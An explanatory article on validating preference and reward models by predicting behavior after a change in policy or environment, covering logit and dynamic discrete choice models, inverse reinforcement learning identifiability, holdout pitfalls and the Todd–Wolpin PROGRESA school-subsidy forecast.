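# Testing estimated preference models by predicting behavior after policies or environments change

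## What it means to test a preference model on changed conditions

A preference model explains people's choices by what they want, using weights that an analyst estimates from their behavior. Transport planners use such models to forecast traffic on a toll road before it opens. Economists use them to forecast how families will respond to a school subsidy, or older workers to a pension rule, and machine-learning researchers use closely related models to infer the goals behind recorded sequences of actions. Much of the models' value lies in counterfactual predictions, which are forecasts about conditions that the data do not contain, such as a toll or subsidy that does not exist yet.

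A changed-conditions test compares a model's counterfactual prediction of how people would behave after a change, such as a new road or subsidy, with what they did after it, without refitting the model.

### From choices to weights

A commuter can drive to work by either of two roads. The highway takes 20 minutes and costs 3 dollars in tolls, while the back road takes 30 minutes and is free. She doesn't take the same road every morning. A random utility model accounts for this by giving each road a total made up of a measured value and a random part. The analyst computes the measured value from things like minutes and dollars. The random part stands for everything the analyst cannot see, such as an errand, the weather, or a mood. In the model, she takes the road with the higher total that morning.

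Suppose the measured value is

$$V = -0.1 \times \text{minutes} - 0.2 \times \text{dollars}.$$

The highway then has a value of −2.6 and the back road −3.0. If the random parts are independent and follow the type-I extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the result is the logit model, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of its measured value:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}, \qquad P(\text{highway}) = \frac{e^{-2.6}}{e^{-2.6}+e^{-3.0}} = \frac{0.0743}{0.0743+0.0498} \approx 0.60.$$

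A commuter choosing between two roads takes the highway on about 60% of mornings. The odds of her taking the highway over the other road, about 1.5 to 1, depend only on those two roads, so they stay the same if a train becomes available. This property, called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), is a strong restriction if the new option closely resembles one of the old ones.

The analyst does not know the weights 0.1 and 0.2 in advance, so she records many mornings on which travel times and tolls differ and picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. If the times and tolls never varied, a driver who ignores tolls and puts a weight of 0.04 on each minute would produce the same 60–40 split. The ratio of the weights is the value this commuter puts on a minute, half a dollar, or 30 dollars an hour, which transport economists call the value of time. Tran, Bui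 and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of travel behavior, attach two conditions to that interpretation. The analyst must fix the scale of the random part, since doubling it along with both weights changes no choice, and unobserved reasons for choosing a road must not be correlated with its time or cost.

A structural model is an economic model that specifies people's constraints and expectations as well as their goals, so an analyst can change any of them in simulation. In *Structural Models*, Galiani and Pantano (2021) use the example of a worker who divides her hours between a job and leisure. She values consumption and free time, her wage and other income limit what she can consume, and the model solves for the working hours she would prefer. Because her wage is part of her budget, not her preferences, an analyst can add a new tax to the budget and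 solve again. According to Galiani and Pantano, the approach assumes that the researcher has correctly identified the person's goal and that the person finds the best way to reach it.

When people choose among a few options repeatedly and weigh later consequences, the structural model is a dynamic discrete choice model. Suppose the commuter first decides whether to drive, and reaches the fork between the two roads only if she does. The value of reaching the fork is the expected value of the better road that morning, which for the logit is, up to a constant, $\log(e^{-2.6}+e^{-3.0}) \approx -2.09$. This is higher than the measured value of either road because on some mornings the random part makes the usually worse road the better one. The analyst adds this value to the value of driving in the earlier decision, and can work backward in the same way through any number of decisions.

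Machine-learning researchers start from a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action, and assume that behavior makes the total large over time. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates that function from observed sequences of actions, though more than one reward function can usually explain the same sequences. Maximum-entropy IRL gives routes with a higher total reward exponentially higher probability and adjusts the reward weights until the model's routes match the recorded trips in average minutes and tolls. It uses the same backward recursion as logit dynamic discrete choice if the random parts of utility are independent extreme-value draws and the current situation contains everything relevant to later choices. Tran and colleagues warn that this shared mathematics does not give a reward and a utility the same behavioral meaning.

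### The test, step by step

A changed-conditions test on the commuter's toll runs as follows.

1. Fit the weights under the old conditions, when the toll was around 3 dollars.
2. Freeze them at 0.1 and 0.2.
3. Alter only what the change alters. The toll rises to 5 dollars, the highway's value falls to −3.0, level with the back road, and the forecast share drops from 60% to 50%.
4. Compare that 50% with what commuters do once they face the new toll.

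Freezing a model's estimates before testing it is easy to neglect, and there can be good reasons to neglect it. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas described how forecasters of his day handled an equation that had missed in the same direction for several periods. They shifted its constant by the average miss, which improved their short-term forecasts. In a test of the equation, the same habit would erase the evidence of each failure by adjusting the next set of estimates to fit it.

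The third step requires a model that separates people's preferences from their circumstances. Tran and colleagues treat road connections as part of the environment, not the reward, and note that a legal prohibition is not necessarily a large negative preference. An analyst who models a ban as a dislike will forecast that drivers stay away after the ban ends. The same review lists possible explanations for a driver's avoidance of a tolled road: sensitivity to price, a school deadline, no access to a vehicle, poor information, a gap in the GPS record, or congestion that other travelers cause. A flexible reward function can represent all six as preferences, but only some of them would respond to a change in the toll.

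A change can also affect things that the authority did not alter. If the highway becomes one minute faster because some drivers leave it, the forecast for the commuter is 52.5% instead of 50%. An analyst who left out this effect on traffic would miss by 2.5 percentage points even if the model's weights were correct.

Researchers can arrange the comparison in advance by setting aside a holdout, data that the modeler does not see during estimation and uses only to check predictions. The cleanest source is a randomized controlled trial, which randomly assigns people or places to a treatment group or a control group. The modeler fits the model to the control group and forecasts the treatment group's behavior, as economists did with PROGRESA, a Mexican school subsidy. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, give two reasons for this design. Random assignment makes the groups similar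 in unmeasured characteristics, so a bad forecast suggests a problem with the model. A holdout also limits the damage from data mining, where a researcher tries specifications until one fits. Firms that run recommender systems make a similar distinction between offline evaluation, which scores a system on logged past behavior, and A/B tests, which randomly assign live users to one of two versions.

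### Why the weights have to stay put

Holding the estimated weights fixed makes sense only if the change in conditions doesn't alter them. Heckman's *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics* (1999) traces the argument to a 1953 paper by the economist Jacob Marschak. If a government has run a policy before, an analyst can forecast its effects without a theory of behavior by looking up what happened last time and correcting for other differences. Marschak considered a tax on a commodity that nobody had taxed, so there was no past result to look up. But buyers had seen prices rise and fall, and a proportional tax at rate τ turns the seller's price P into P(1 + τ) for the buyer. An analyst who knows how demand and supply respond to price can therefore insert the tax and solve for the new price and quantity.

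That solution works only if the tax leaves the parameters unchanged and the new policy is linked to something that has already varied. Suppose the commuter's highway has never had a toll. The weight on dollars is then estimated from changes in the cost of fuel, and the forecast assumes that drivers treat a dollar of toll like a dollar of fuel, which they may not. Heckman describes a case with no such link, a policy of random taxes in an economy that has known only predictable ones. Even correctly estimated parameters don't help there. Past prices must also have covered the levels that the tax will produce, unless responses are assumed to be straight lines, as Marschak assumed. With straight lines, a few observations determine the response at every price.

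Lucas added that people act partly on what they expect, and that a policy can change their expectations, so behavior that looked like a fixed trait can change with the policy. One example is the investment tax credit, which lets firms deduct part of the cost of new equipment from their taxes. The standard forecasts of the time treated every change in the credit as permanent, but a firm that expects the credit to lapse has an extra reason to buy this year. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, the effect of switching the credit on in Lucas's formula is proportional to 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.29 if firms believe it is permanent, and to 2 + 0.14 − 0.15 = 1.99 if they are used to credits that come often and never last. The second effect is about seven times the first. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio is about 4.5. Both ratios assume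 that firms adjust fully within a year, and Lucas expected more realistic delays to shrink the 4.5 somewhat. He still concluded that such models could not compare policies, however well they had forecast the next few quarters.

Policy invariance is the assumption that estimated preferences stay the same when the policy or environment changes. Galiani and Pantano build this assumption into their definition of "structure" as whatever is stable under changes in the environment. A structural model meets Lucas's objection by estimating preferences and then deriving behavior anew for each policy, using the expectations that go with that policy. Whether preferences actually stay the same is an empirical question. Heckman wrote in 1999 that economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters, and he called the evidence for Lucas's own explanation of drifting estimates controversial. Calling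 a parameter structural is therefore a hypothesis, which a test on changed conditions can contradict.

Some forecasts don't need a full preference model. Galiani and Pantano point out that if wages have varied for reasons unrelated to workers' tastes, an analyst can measure the effect of wages on hours directly. Forecasting the effects of a country's first income tax, with complicated brackets, may call for the full model.

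### Four kinds of change

When only prices or payoffs change, the commuter still has the same two roads and travel times, so the model predicts the response entirely from its weight on dollars. As in Marschak's case, the prediction can fail if the new toll is outside the range of past costs or if people treat the payment differently from earlier ones.

If a tunnel opens, the model must assign a value to an option nobody in the data has chosen, and if a bridge closes, it must predict where the displaced drivers will go. Heckman mentions two ways to handle new goods. Kelvin Lancaster treated a new good as a new bundle of characteristics that old goods already had, so the weights on those characteristics carry over. Thomas Domencich and Daniel McFadden assumed that the unobserved features of a new option are independent draws of the same kind as those of the old options. Both approaches describe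 the tunnel by its travel time, its cost and a random part, and the old data can't show whether commuters dislike tunnels themselves.

Changes in how actions lead to outcomes are harder to spot. Suppose the highway used to take a reliable 20 minutes, but now takes 15 minutes on four mornings out of five and 40 on the fifth, without warning. The average is still 20 minutes, so a model that weighs average minutes but not reliability forecasts the same 60% as before. A commuter whose shift starts at exactly eight may well stop taking the highway.

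Finally, the population can change. An analyst may apply the fitted formula to another town, where incomes are half as high and people are unlikely to value their time at 30 dollars an hour. A trial that draws both groups from the same town cannot show whether the formula fails in the other one. Todd and Wolpin list extending a program to different populations among the uses of structural models, so analysts regularly assume that a fitted formula will carry over.

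Real reforms mix these kinds of changes. A new toll lane adds an option with its own price and changes travel times on the other lanes by drawing traffic away from them.

### What counts as a pass

Todd and Wolpin would call a model potentially useful if its forecasts are "sufficiently" accurate, but they put that word in quotation marks themselves and give no threshold. Passing the test may mean that the forecast had the right sign, that its size fell within the experiment's confidence interval, or that its error was lower than that of a simple benchmark.

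Suppose a highway authority randomly assigns 6,000 commuters, half to the old toll of $3 and half to a toll of $5. On a given morning, 60% of the first group and 54% of the second take the highway. The estimated effect is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −8.5 to −3.5. A preference model had forecast a fall of 10 points. The forecast has the right sign but falls outside the interval. Its error is 4 points, compared with 6 for a forecast of no change. If the authority had recruited only 750 commuters per group and observed the same shares, the interval would run from −11 to −1 and include the model's forecast.

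| Criterion | 3,000 commuters per group | 750 commuters per group |
|---|---|---|
| Right sign | pass | pass |
| Inside the 95% interval | fail | pass |
| Lower error than "no change" | pass | pass |
| Lower error than a neighboring road's record (a fall of 5 points) | fail | fail |

The sign is the easiest criterion to meet here, because almost anyone could guess without a model that fewer people will drive on a road that costs more. Getting it right means more where theory and common sense predict different signs. The interval criterion is easier to meet in small trials, because their intervals are wider. With 100 commuters per group, the interval would run from about −20 to +8 points, so even a model that forecast a 5-point rise in highway use would pass.

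How well a model appears to perform depends on the benchmark it is compared with. In the last row of the table, the benchmark is a similar toll increase on a neighboring road, which cut that road's use by 5 points. An analyst who used that figure as the forecast would have been off by 1 point. This is Marschak's look-up, and it is hard to beat when a good precedent exists. If nobody has levied a toll of that kind before, the only benchmarks are "no change" or someone's guess, and a model can beat those with a fairly poor forecast.

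## Why a change in conditions tests more than fresh data does

Two models can predict the same choices under present conditions but opposite responses to a change, and more data from present conditions can't show which is right. For example, an analyst could test her model on held-out trips from a road at its old toll, without waiting for a new one. This can reveal that the model has fitted noise, but it can't distinguish between models that differ only in how they predict drivers will respond to a new toll.

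### Two models of one fork

People leave a concert hall, A, through one of two doors. The left door leads to room B and the right door to room C, and each room has a single exit to the street. According to records, 73% of people take the left door.

One analyst supposes that people want to come out on B's side of the building, perhaps because the subway is there. Her exit model puts a value of 1 on exiting at B and 0 on everything else. Another analyst supposes that people simply like turning left. His left-turn model puts a value of 1 on the action "left" and 0 on everything else. With logit choice and no discounting of the next step, both models give

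$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{0}} \approx 0.73.$$

Now builders rearrange the corridors so that the left door leads to C and the right door to B. The exit model predicts that 27% of people will go left. The left-turn model still predicts 73%.

After the change, a few people's choices are enough to distinguish the models. If seven of the first ten people turn right, that result is $e^4 \approx 55$ times as probable under the exit model as under the left-turn model. Ten million records from the old layout would be equally probable under both. Tran and colleagues grade evidence about travel models similarly. They use held-out trips to measure how well a model predicts for the population and network it was fitted to, but require an intervention, or artificial data whose true parameters the researcher knows, to support a claim to have recovered people's preferences.

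### How one behavior fits many rewards

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the basic maneuver in 1999 under the name potential shaping. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define it as follows. Take a reward R for going from situation s to situation s′ by action a, attach an arbitrary number Φ to every situation (zero once the trip has ended), and form

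$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor, the weight people give the next step relative to the present one. Whatever a person gains on entering a situation she loses on leaving it, so the additions cancel along any path, apart from a term at the start that is the same for every option. Behavior doesn't change.

Two steps turn the exit model into the left-turn model. The first sets Φ to 1 in room B and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 1, which lowers the value of exiting at B from 1 to 0 and raises the value of walking from the hall into B from 0 to 1. In the old layout the left door always led to B, so the data include no one reaching C through it, and the analyst can give that move any value. The second step gives it 1, and gives 0 to entering B through the right door.

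Skalse and colleagues use the name S′-redistribution for the second step, which is any reassignment of rewards across outcomes that leaves each action's average reward unchanged under the current layout. They prove that for people who choose by a logit rule, or by the closely related rule behind maximum-entropy IRL, shaping and redistribution are the only sources of ambiguity. We would learn less from people who never err. If everyone took the left door, a value of 0.01 on B's exit would fit as well as 100, whereas we can infer the strength of the preference from a 73–27 split.

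The second step causes the error when the corridors change, because it treats effects of the old layout as part of people's tastes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows more generally that for any two layouts that differ at all, some pair of reward functions fits behavior on the first equally well but has different best behavior on the second. Transfer therefore cannot be guaranteed, though a particular estimated reward may still transfer well. The paper proves a corresponding result for changes in the discount factor, which the concert hall can illustrate. Suppose long queues form inside B and C, so that people give half weight to whatever they get at the exits. The exit model's forecast then drops to 62%, while the left-turn model's stays at 73%.

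Economists had met the problem earlier in dynamic discrete choice models. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone are not enough to identify these models, and *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) showed how much they leave undetermined. An analyst may choose any discount factor, any distribution for the random parts of utility, and any present and future preferences for one reference option, and exactly one set of current values for the other options will then reproduce the observed choices. The proof assumes that people look ahead and know the true odds of what follows each choice, so the result does not depend on confusion or irrationality.

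Magnac and Thesmar recall Charles Manski's conclusion that every forward-looking model has a static counterpart, with a discount factor of zero, that fits equally well. The left-turn model is the static counterpart of the exit model. In it, the door itself has the value that people in the exit model expect to receive later.

If the analyst is sure of the discount factor and of the random parts, she can still recover the difference in value between two whole sequences of choices. For the commuter with two roads, one sequence is the highway today and the back road tomorrow, and the other is the back road on both days. Both continue with the commuter's best choices from then on. But the analyst cannot recover how much of that difference comes from today's trip.

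### Which forecasts survive

For some changes, the two analysts' disagreement doesn't affect the forecast. Suppose the hall offers a voucher, worth 0.5 in the models' units, to anyone who exits at B. Both models add 0.5 to the same option, and both forecasts rise to 82%. The table compares the models' forecasts of the share taking the left door under this change and three others.

| Change | Exit model | Left-turn model |
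|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 73% |
| Voucher worth 0.5 for exiting at B | 82% | 82% |
| Whatever people get at B's exit doubles | 88% | 73% |
| New passage from C to B | 42% | 58% |
| Left and right doors swap destinations | 27% | 73% |

The forecasts agree when the change adds a known amount to a known option and leaves the layout the same. They differ when the change alters which choices lead where, or when it multiplies a value whose location is uncertain. For example, the left-turn model assigns no value to B's exit, so doubling the value there doesn't affect its forecast.

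Choice data can therefore determine a model's forecast even when they don't fully determine the model. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021) start from this point in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, and derive conditions under which it holds for a broad class of changes, including new choice sets and payoff changes that are not simple additions. They find that choice data determine some counterfactuals but not others, both for a firm deciding whether to enter or leave a market and for farmers deciding how to use their land.

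Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues say in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that only a narrow set of counterfactuals has a single answer in these models, so they study how much an analyst can learn about the rest. The concert hall example shows how such an analysis works. Suppose a mixed model puts a value of x on exiting at B and 1 − x on turning left, with x anywhere between 0 and 1. Every such mixture fits the old records, but after the swap the mixtures forecast anything from 27% to 73% going left. If the analyst assumes that a liking for left turns accounts for at most a fifth of the total, the range narrows to 27–35%. This range is still testable, because the analyst would have to give up that assumption if 60% went left.

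The assumed distribution of the random parts also affects the forecast. In the left-turn model no room has any value, yet a new passage from C to B cuts the forecast share from 73% to 58%. The whole drop comes from the logit assumption. People who reach C now have two ways on, and in a logit model two ways are worth more than one, as with the commuter's two roads. *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness* (2019) notes that the assumed distribution enters a dynamic model twice, once in estimation and again when the analyst solves the model under the new conditions. A mistake in that distribution is hard to detect from the old data, because a different distribution with different values can fit them equally well.

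### Learning from several environments

A second layout can help when the first leaves the values ambiguous. Let x be the value of exiting at B and y the value of turning left. In the old layout, the log-odds of going left are x + y, so the 73% share implies x + y = 1. In the swapped layout, they are y − x. If the share there is 27%, then y − x = −1, and the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0.

Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch in 2021, and Paul Rolland and colleagues in 2022, worked out when this happens in general. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, summarize the condition for two environments that share a reward and have the same set of situations S. Write P⁰ and P¹ for the tables of probabilities that each action leads to each next situation, and E for the matrix that copies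 a number attached to a situation onto every action available there. The data determine the reward up to an added constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E-\gamma P^0,\;\; E-\gamma P^1\,\big] = 2|S|-1.$$

Each block has one column per situation, and its columns span the shaping adjustments that behavior in that environment cannot reveal. Adding the same constant to the reward everywhere does not change behavior in either environment, so the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. If the rank equals 2|S| − 1, that constant is the only adjustment that behavior in the two environments cannot reveal. Exact transfer to all new environments near some starting point also requires determining the reward up to a constant.

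An analyst can also rule out the left-turn model before seeing any data by assuming that rewards depend only on where people are, not on which action took them there. This assumption is a claim about people that behavior in a second environment could contradict.

The rank condition assumes that the analyst knows the exact probability of every choice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that it can badly mislead an analyst who has only finite records. In their counterexample, people get a reward of 1 in one of two situations, but the analyst infers a penalty of 1. In the first environment, people's actions have no effect on which situation they end up in, so the analyst can learn nothing about the reward from their choices. In the second, their actions have only a slight effect. The reversed reward fits the behavior in both environments exactly or almost exactly, and the rank condition holds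 however slight the effect is. In a third environment, where people can choose to stay in the rewarding situation, the reversed reward favors leaving.

The corresponding case at the concert hall is an usher who sends 2% of the people who take the left door to C instead of B. The exit model then predicts that 72.7% of people will go left, and the left-turn model predicts 73.1%. Telling the models apart at two standard errors takes about 50,000 people, whereas ten were more than enough after a full swap. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are, based on the angles between the sets of adjustments that are undetectable in each one. Two sufficiently different environments guarantee approximate transfer to any environment, while a single environment guarantees it only for small changes to that environment.

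### Transfer in simulation

Machine-learning researchers long assumed that rewards were better than copied behavior. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) repeated Stuart Russell's point that a reward function is inherently more transferable than a policy, the rule for what a person does in each situation, because a slight change in the environment would probably ruin the policy and leave the reward intact. That is true of a person's actual reward, but an estimated reward may reflect the old environment, as the value on the left door does.

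Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They generated random environments with 20 situations and 5 actions, and had a simulated expert with a known reward act in some of them. After 100 recorded demonstrations, they tested each method in 1,000 new environments. Methods that learned a reward used it to compute the best behavior for each new environment, while methods that copied behavior applied what they had copied. The table reports the loss in the worst of the 1,000 environments, measured against the best possible behavior under the expert's true reward and multiplied by 100. Each column describes the ten environments available for training.

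| What the method learned | Training environments evenly different | Training environments unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Reward, from one environment, by adversarial training (GAIL) | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| Copied behavior, from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| One policy that imitates experts across environments (RIME) | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward, from all ten environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
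| Reward, from environments picked for information | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With one training environment, copying the expert beat inferring the expert's reward in both columns. GAIL, which learns a reward-like signal by training a learner against a classifier that distinguishes it from the expert, did worst. With ten evenly different environments, the loss from reward learning fell to about a sixth of its single-environment level, and even the imitation method came close. In that column, variety in the training conditions mattered far more than the choice between rewards and policies. Variety mattered less when most of the ten environments were similar and a few were isolated, because visiting each in turn wasted demonstrations on near-duplicates.

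Villin and colleagues also split the loss in a new environment into two terms. The first shrinks with more demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal, so more demonstrations in those environments don't reduce it. This term formalizes the problem with the ten million useless records from the old concert hall.

Their method picks the next environment where the expert's behavior would be most informative, given what the learner already knows. In a second experiment, with 100 random mazes of 49 squares, it was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn was after 100. Many of the mazes it picked were unsolvable. If walls block every goal and the rest of the maze is open, the simulated expert wanders at random, which shows that no other square attracts it. An analyst might learn something similar about drivers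 from a closed road.

All of this evidence makes the models look better than they would with real people, because the simulated expert chooses by precisely the rule that the estimator assumes, with a known amount of randomness, in environments small enough to solve exactly. The experiments isolate the ambiguity of rewards, and data from real people would add other errors. Villin and colleagues review other recent work that tries to cope with the ambiguity. Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli look for rewards that work reasonably well across all the candidates that fit the data. Guang-Yuan Hao and colleagues (2026) derive guarantees for moving from one source environment to one specified target, provided the source data cover the situations that matter in the target.

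### When fresh data favor the wrong model

So far fresh data have merely failed to separate two models. They can also rank the models in the wrong order. A kiosk sells ice cream at \$2 on cool days and \$4 on hot days, and has equally many of each. Its daily sales follow

$$Q = 100 - 10P + D,$$

where P is the price and D is 8 on hot days and −8 on cool ones. The analyst has no record of the weather. She sees 68 cones sold on days when the price is \$4 and 72 on days when it is \$2, and draws the line Q = 76 − 2P. Each extra dollar appears to cost the kiosk two sales, when it really costs ten. The least-squares slope is the true slope plus the covariance of price and hidden demand divided by the variance of price, here −10 + 8/1 = −2.

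A second analyst knows the true slope because the kiosk once set its prices at random for a few weeks. His forecast is Q = 100 − 10P. Both analysts then forecast next month's sales, with the kiosk's pricing habits unchanged. The first analyst's line is right every day. The second analyst forecasts 60 cones on hot days and 80 on cool ones, and is off by 8 cones every day.

The biased line predicts better because price is informative about the weather, and it stays informative as long as the kiosk keeps the same pricing rule. Real sales would add noise, but the result would hold on average. Of all straight lines, the biased one has the smallest expected squared error under the old pricing rule, so it will have the lowest error on a large enough holdout collected under that rule.

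Then the owner decides to charge \$5 every day. The first analyst forecasts 66 cones. Actual sales average 50, as the second analyst predicted, with 58 on hot days and 42 on cool ones. The forecasting error grows if the owner uses the forecasts to choose a price. According to the biased line, revenue peaks at \$19, a price at which nobody buys ice cream, but it actually peaks at \$5.

Economists call the link between price and hidden demand endogeneity. Ebbes, Papies and van Heerde (2011), in *The Sense and Non-Sense of Holdout Sample Validation*, examined how it affects holdouts in marketing, where firms routinely set prices and promotions in response to demand that the analyst cannot observe. The problem depends on how the holdout was created. A random tenth of the kiosk's old sales records reflects the old pricing habits. Todd and Wolpin recommend using the treatment group of a randomized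 trial as a holdout. Its conditions are assigned at random, so the price or subsidy is unrelated to the weather.

### What a single change can separate

A changed-conditions test has the same weakness in a milder form. It can distinguish between models only if their forecasts for that change differ by more than the noise in the data. A trial of the voucher would find about 82% of people going left, which fits both analysts' forecasts, even though their forecasts for a swap are 46 points apart. Models that disagree about why people choose as they do often make similar forecasts for a subsidy of known size, so a model can pass a subsidy trial even if its explanation is wrong.

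The swap is a harder test, but it too fails to distinguish some rival models. An arrival model puts a value of 1 on reaching room B, perhaps because it has a bar, and none on the exit. Like the exit model, it forecasts 27% going left after the swap, and the two models also make the same forecasts for the voucher and the new passage from C to B. Their forecasts would differ if the builders restored the original corridors, bricked up B's exit, and led everyone who enters B on to the exit at C. The exit model would then forecast an even split between the doors, because nobody could come out at B, while the arrival model would forecast 73% going left. An owner planning to close that exit could not use a voucher or a swap to choose between these models, and would need a trial in which people can reach B but not leave from it.

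## The PROGRESA school subsidies in Mexico

In 1997 the Mexican government began paying poor rural families to keep their children in school. The program was called PROGRESA, and later Oportunidades and then Prospera. It is probably the best-known setting for testing whether estimated preference models can predict behavior after conditions change. The government began it as a randomized trial, and the economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin used data on families who had received no subsidy to forecast its effects.

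### The program and the trial

A family received a monthly payment for each child who attended at least 85% of school days, which principals and teachers verified. In the 1998–99 school year, the payment began at 70 pesos in third grade and reached 135 in sixth. In seventh grade, the start of junior secondary school, it jumped to 210 pesos for girls and 200 for boys, and by ninth grade it was 255 and 225. Older children got more because they could earn more by working, and girls got more because fewer of them had traditionally gone on to secondary school. Together with smaller health and nutrition benefits, the payments came to about a quarter of the average family's income.

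For the trial, the government randomly assigned 506 villages in seven states, 320 to the program and 186 to a control group. Interviewers surveyed the households twice before the first checks went out in the fall of 1998, and three times afterward. The program raised attendance by 5 to 15 percentage points after one year, depending on age and sex, according to Todd and Wolpin's 2023 review. Most of the gain was among children aged 12 to 15. Nearly all children between 7 and 11 were already in school, but by age 15 only 48% of boys and 40% of girls were.

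School was free through ninth grade with or without the program, so parents had never faced a price of schooling from which an analyst could extrapolate, whereas the buyers in Marschak's example had seen prices rise and fall before the tax.

### What the households choose

In *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, Todd and Wolpin (2003) built a dynamic discrete choice model of a married couple. The couple decides every year whether to have another child, until the wife reaches her early forties. They also decide whether each child aged 6 to 15 will go to school, stay at home or, from age 12, work for pay. A couple with three children aged 12 to 15 can have 2 × 3³ = 54 options in a single year. The couple looks ahead to the wife's 59th year, giving each year 95% of the weight of the one before.

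The couple values consumption, which equals the parents' income plus whatever the children earn, since the model allows no saving or borrowing. They also value the number of children they have, the children's average schooling, and each child who has finished sixth or ninth grade. Children at home contribute to the household, for instance by looking after younger siblings. Sending a child to secondary school lowers the couple's utility by an amount that depends on the distance to the nearest one, and sending a child who has fallen behind may lower it further. Tastes vary randomly from year to year and differ permanently among three types of family, which the analyst cannot observe directly. The most common type, 56% of families, sends about 85% of its 12-to-15-year-olds to school. In the second most common type, 36% of families, only 37% of girls and 50% of boys that age attend.

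Todd and Wolpin fitted the model to landless families, using data from the control villages in 1997 and 1998 and from the program villages in 1997. They held out the 1998 data from the program villages, the only data from villages already receiving the subsidy. The utility function has about fifty terms, and they chose its form partly based on how well earlier versions had fitted the data. Testing the model on held-out data guards against this kind of data mining.

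To forecast the subsidy's effect, Todd and Wolpin added the payment for each child in school to the family's income and solved the couple's decision problem again with the same preferences.

### Wages in place of subsidies

Todd and Wolpin explain why this can work with a simpler family that has one child and makes one decision. The child either goes to school or works for a wage w. On average the parents value a year of school at α pesos, plus a random part ε that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They choose school if α + ε is at least w. A subsidy of b pesos for attendance lowers the bar from w to w − b, so

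$$P(\text{school}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha - w + b}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The subsidy has exactly the same effect as a cut of b pesos in the child's wage. Nobody in the data has received a subsidy, but wages differ from child to child, and an analyst who knows how parents respond to wages can work out how they would respond to b.

Suppose 69% of children who could earn 4,000 pesos a year attend school, as do 50% of those who could earn 6,000. Only α = 6,000 and σ = 4,000 fit both figures. The model then predicts that a subsidy of 2,000 pesos would raise attendance from 50% to 69% among children who could earn 6,000, matching the share already observed at a wage of 4,000. Among children who could earn 4,000, it predicts a rise from 69% to 84%. The 84% figure depends on the assumption of a normal distribution, because no one in the data had a wage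 of 2,000.

Some of these assumptions are avoidable. With y for the parents' income and s equal to 1 if the child attends and 0 if not, the family's consumption under the subsidy is

$$c = y + w(1-s) + bs = (y+b) + (w-b)(1-s).$$

The right-hand side is the budget of an unsubsidized family whose income is b higher and whose child's wage is b lower. A family with an income of 12,000 pesos, a wage offer of 6,000 and a subsidy of 2,000 should therefore behave like an unsubsidized family with an income of 14,000 and an offer of 4,000. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, use such equivalences to build a matching method that forecasts a program's effect by comparing untreated families with each other. The method doesn't require a formula for utility or a normal distribution, but it does require enough comparison families at the shifted income and wage, and their unobserved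 tastes must not vary with the wage.

Wages are the weak point in practice. Only about 8% of children aged 12 to 15 worked for pay, so the data don't show what most of the others could have earned. Todd and Wolpin had to estimate those wages, and their comparison of actual and predicted wages covers just 163 working children. To separate wages from tastes, they assume that a village's distance from the nearest city affects what children can earn but not how much parents value school. However, the estimated effect of distance on children's wages is only a quarter of its standard error. They point out that the model can in principle be estimated without distance, because a child's age enters the wage formula differently from the utility function. If distance contributes so little, the forecast of the subsidy's effect must depend heavily on these assumed formulas.

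### The forecast against the trial

Attendance among children aged 6 to 11 was already close to 100%. The model predicted that 97.1% of both girls and boys in this group would attend under the subsidy, and the actual figures were 98.5% for girls and 98.7% for boys. The table shows the results for older children. "Behind" means that a child has completed fewer grades than one who started at 6 and never missed or repeated a year.

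| Children in the program villages, 1998 | Actual attendance | Forecast attendance | Gain measured in the trial (points) | Forecast gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls 12–15 | 74.4% | 74.9% | 7.9 to 11.5 | 6.4 to 10.1 |
| Girls 12–15, behind | 71.4% | 72.3% | 12.7 to 14.5 | 8.2 to 10.7 |
| Girls 13–15, behind, finished sixth grade | 51.5% | 58.7% | 7.1 to 21.2 | 16.2 to 25.9 |
| Boys 12–15 | 76.3% | 77.1% | 3.1 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
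| Boys 12–15, behind | 71.6% | 72.9% | 4.0 to 7.4 | 10.6 to 11.8 |
| Boys 13–15, behind, finished sixth grade | 58.3% | 66.7% | 0.8 to 5.7 | 13.7 to 19.0 |

The measured gains are ranges because Todd and Wolpin calculated them in three ways: the gap between program and control villages in 1998, the change in the program villages from 1997 to 1998, and the 1998 gap minus the 1997 gap. The forecast gains are ranges because Todd and Wolpin made a forecast for each of the three unsubsidized groups, subtracting the group's actual attendance from its predicted attendance with the subsidy.

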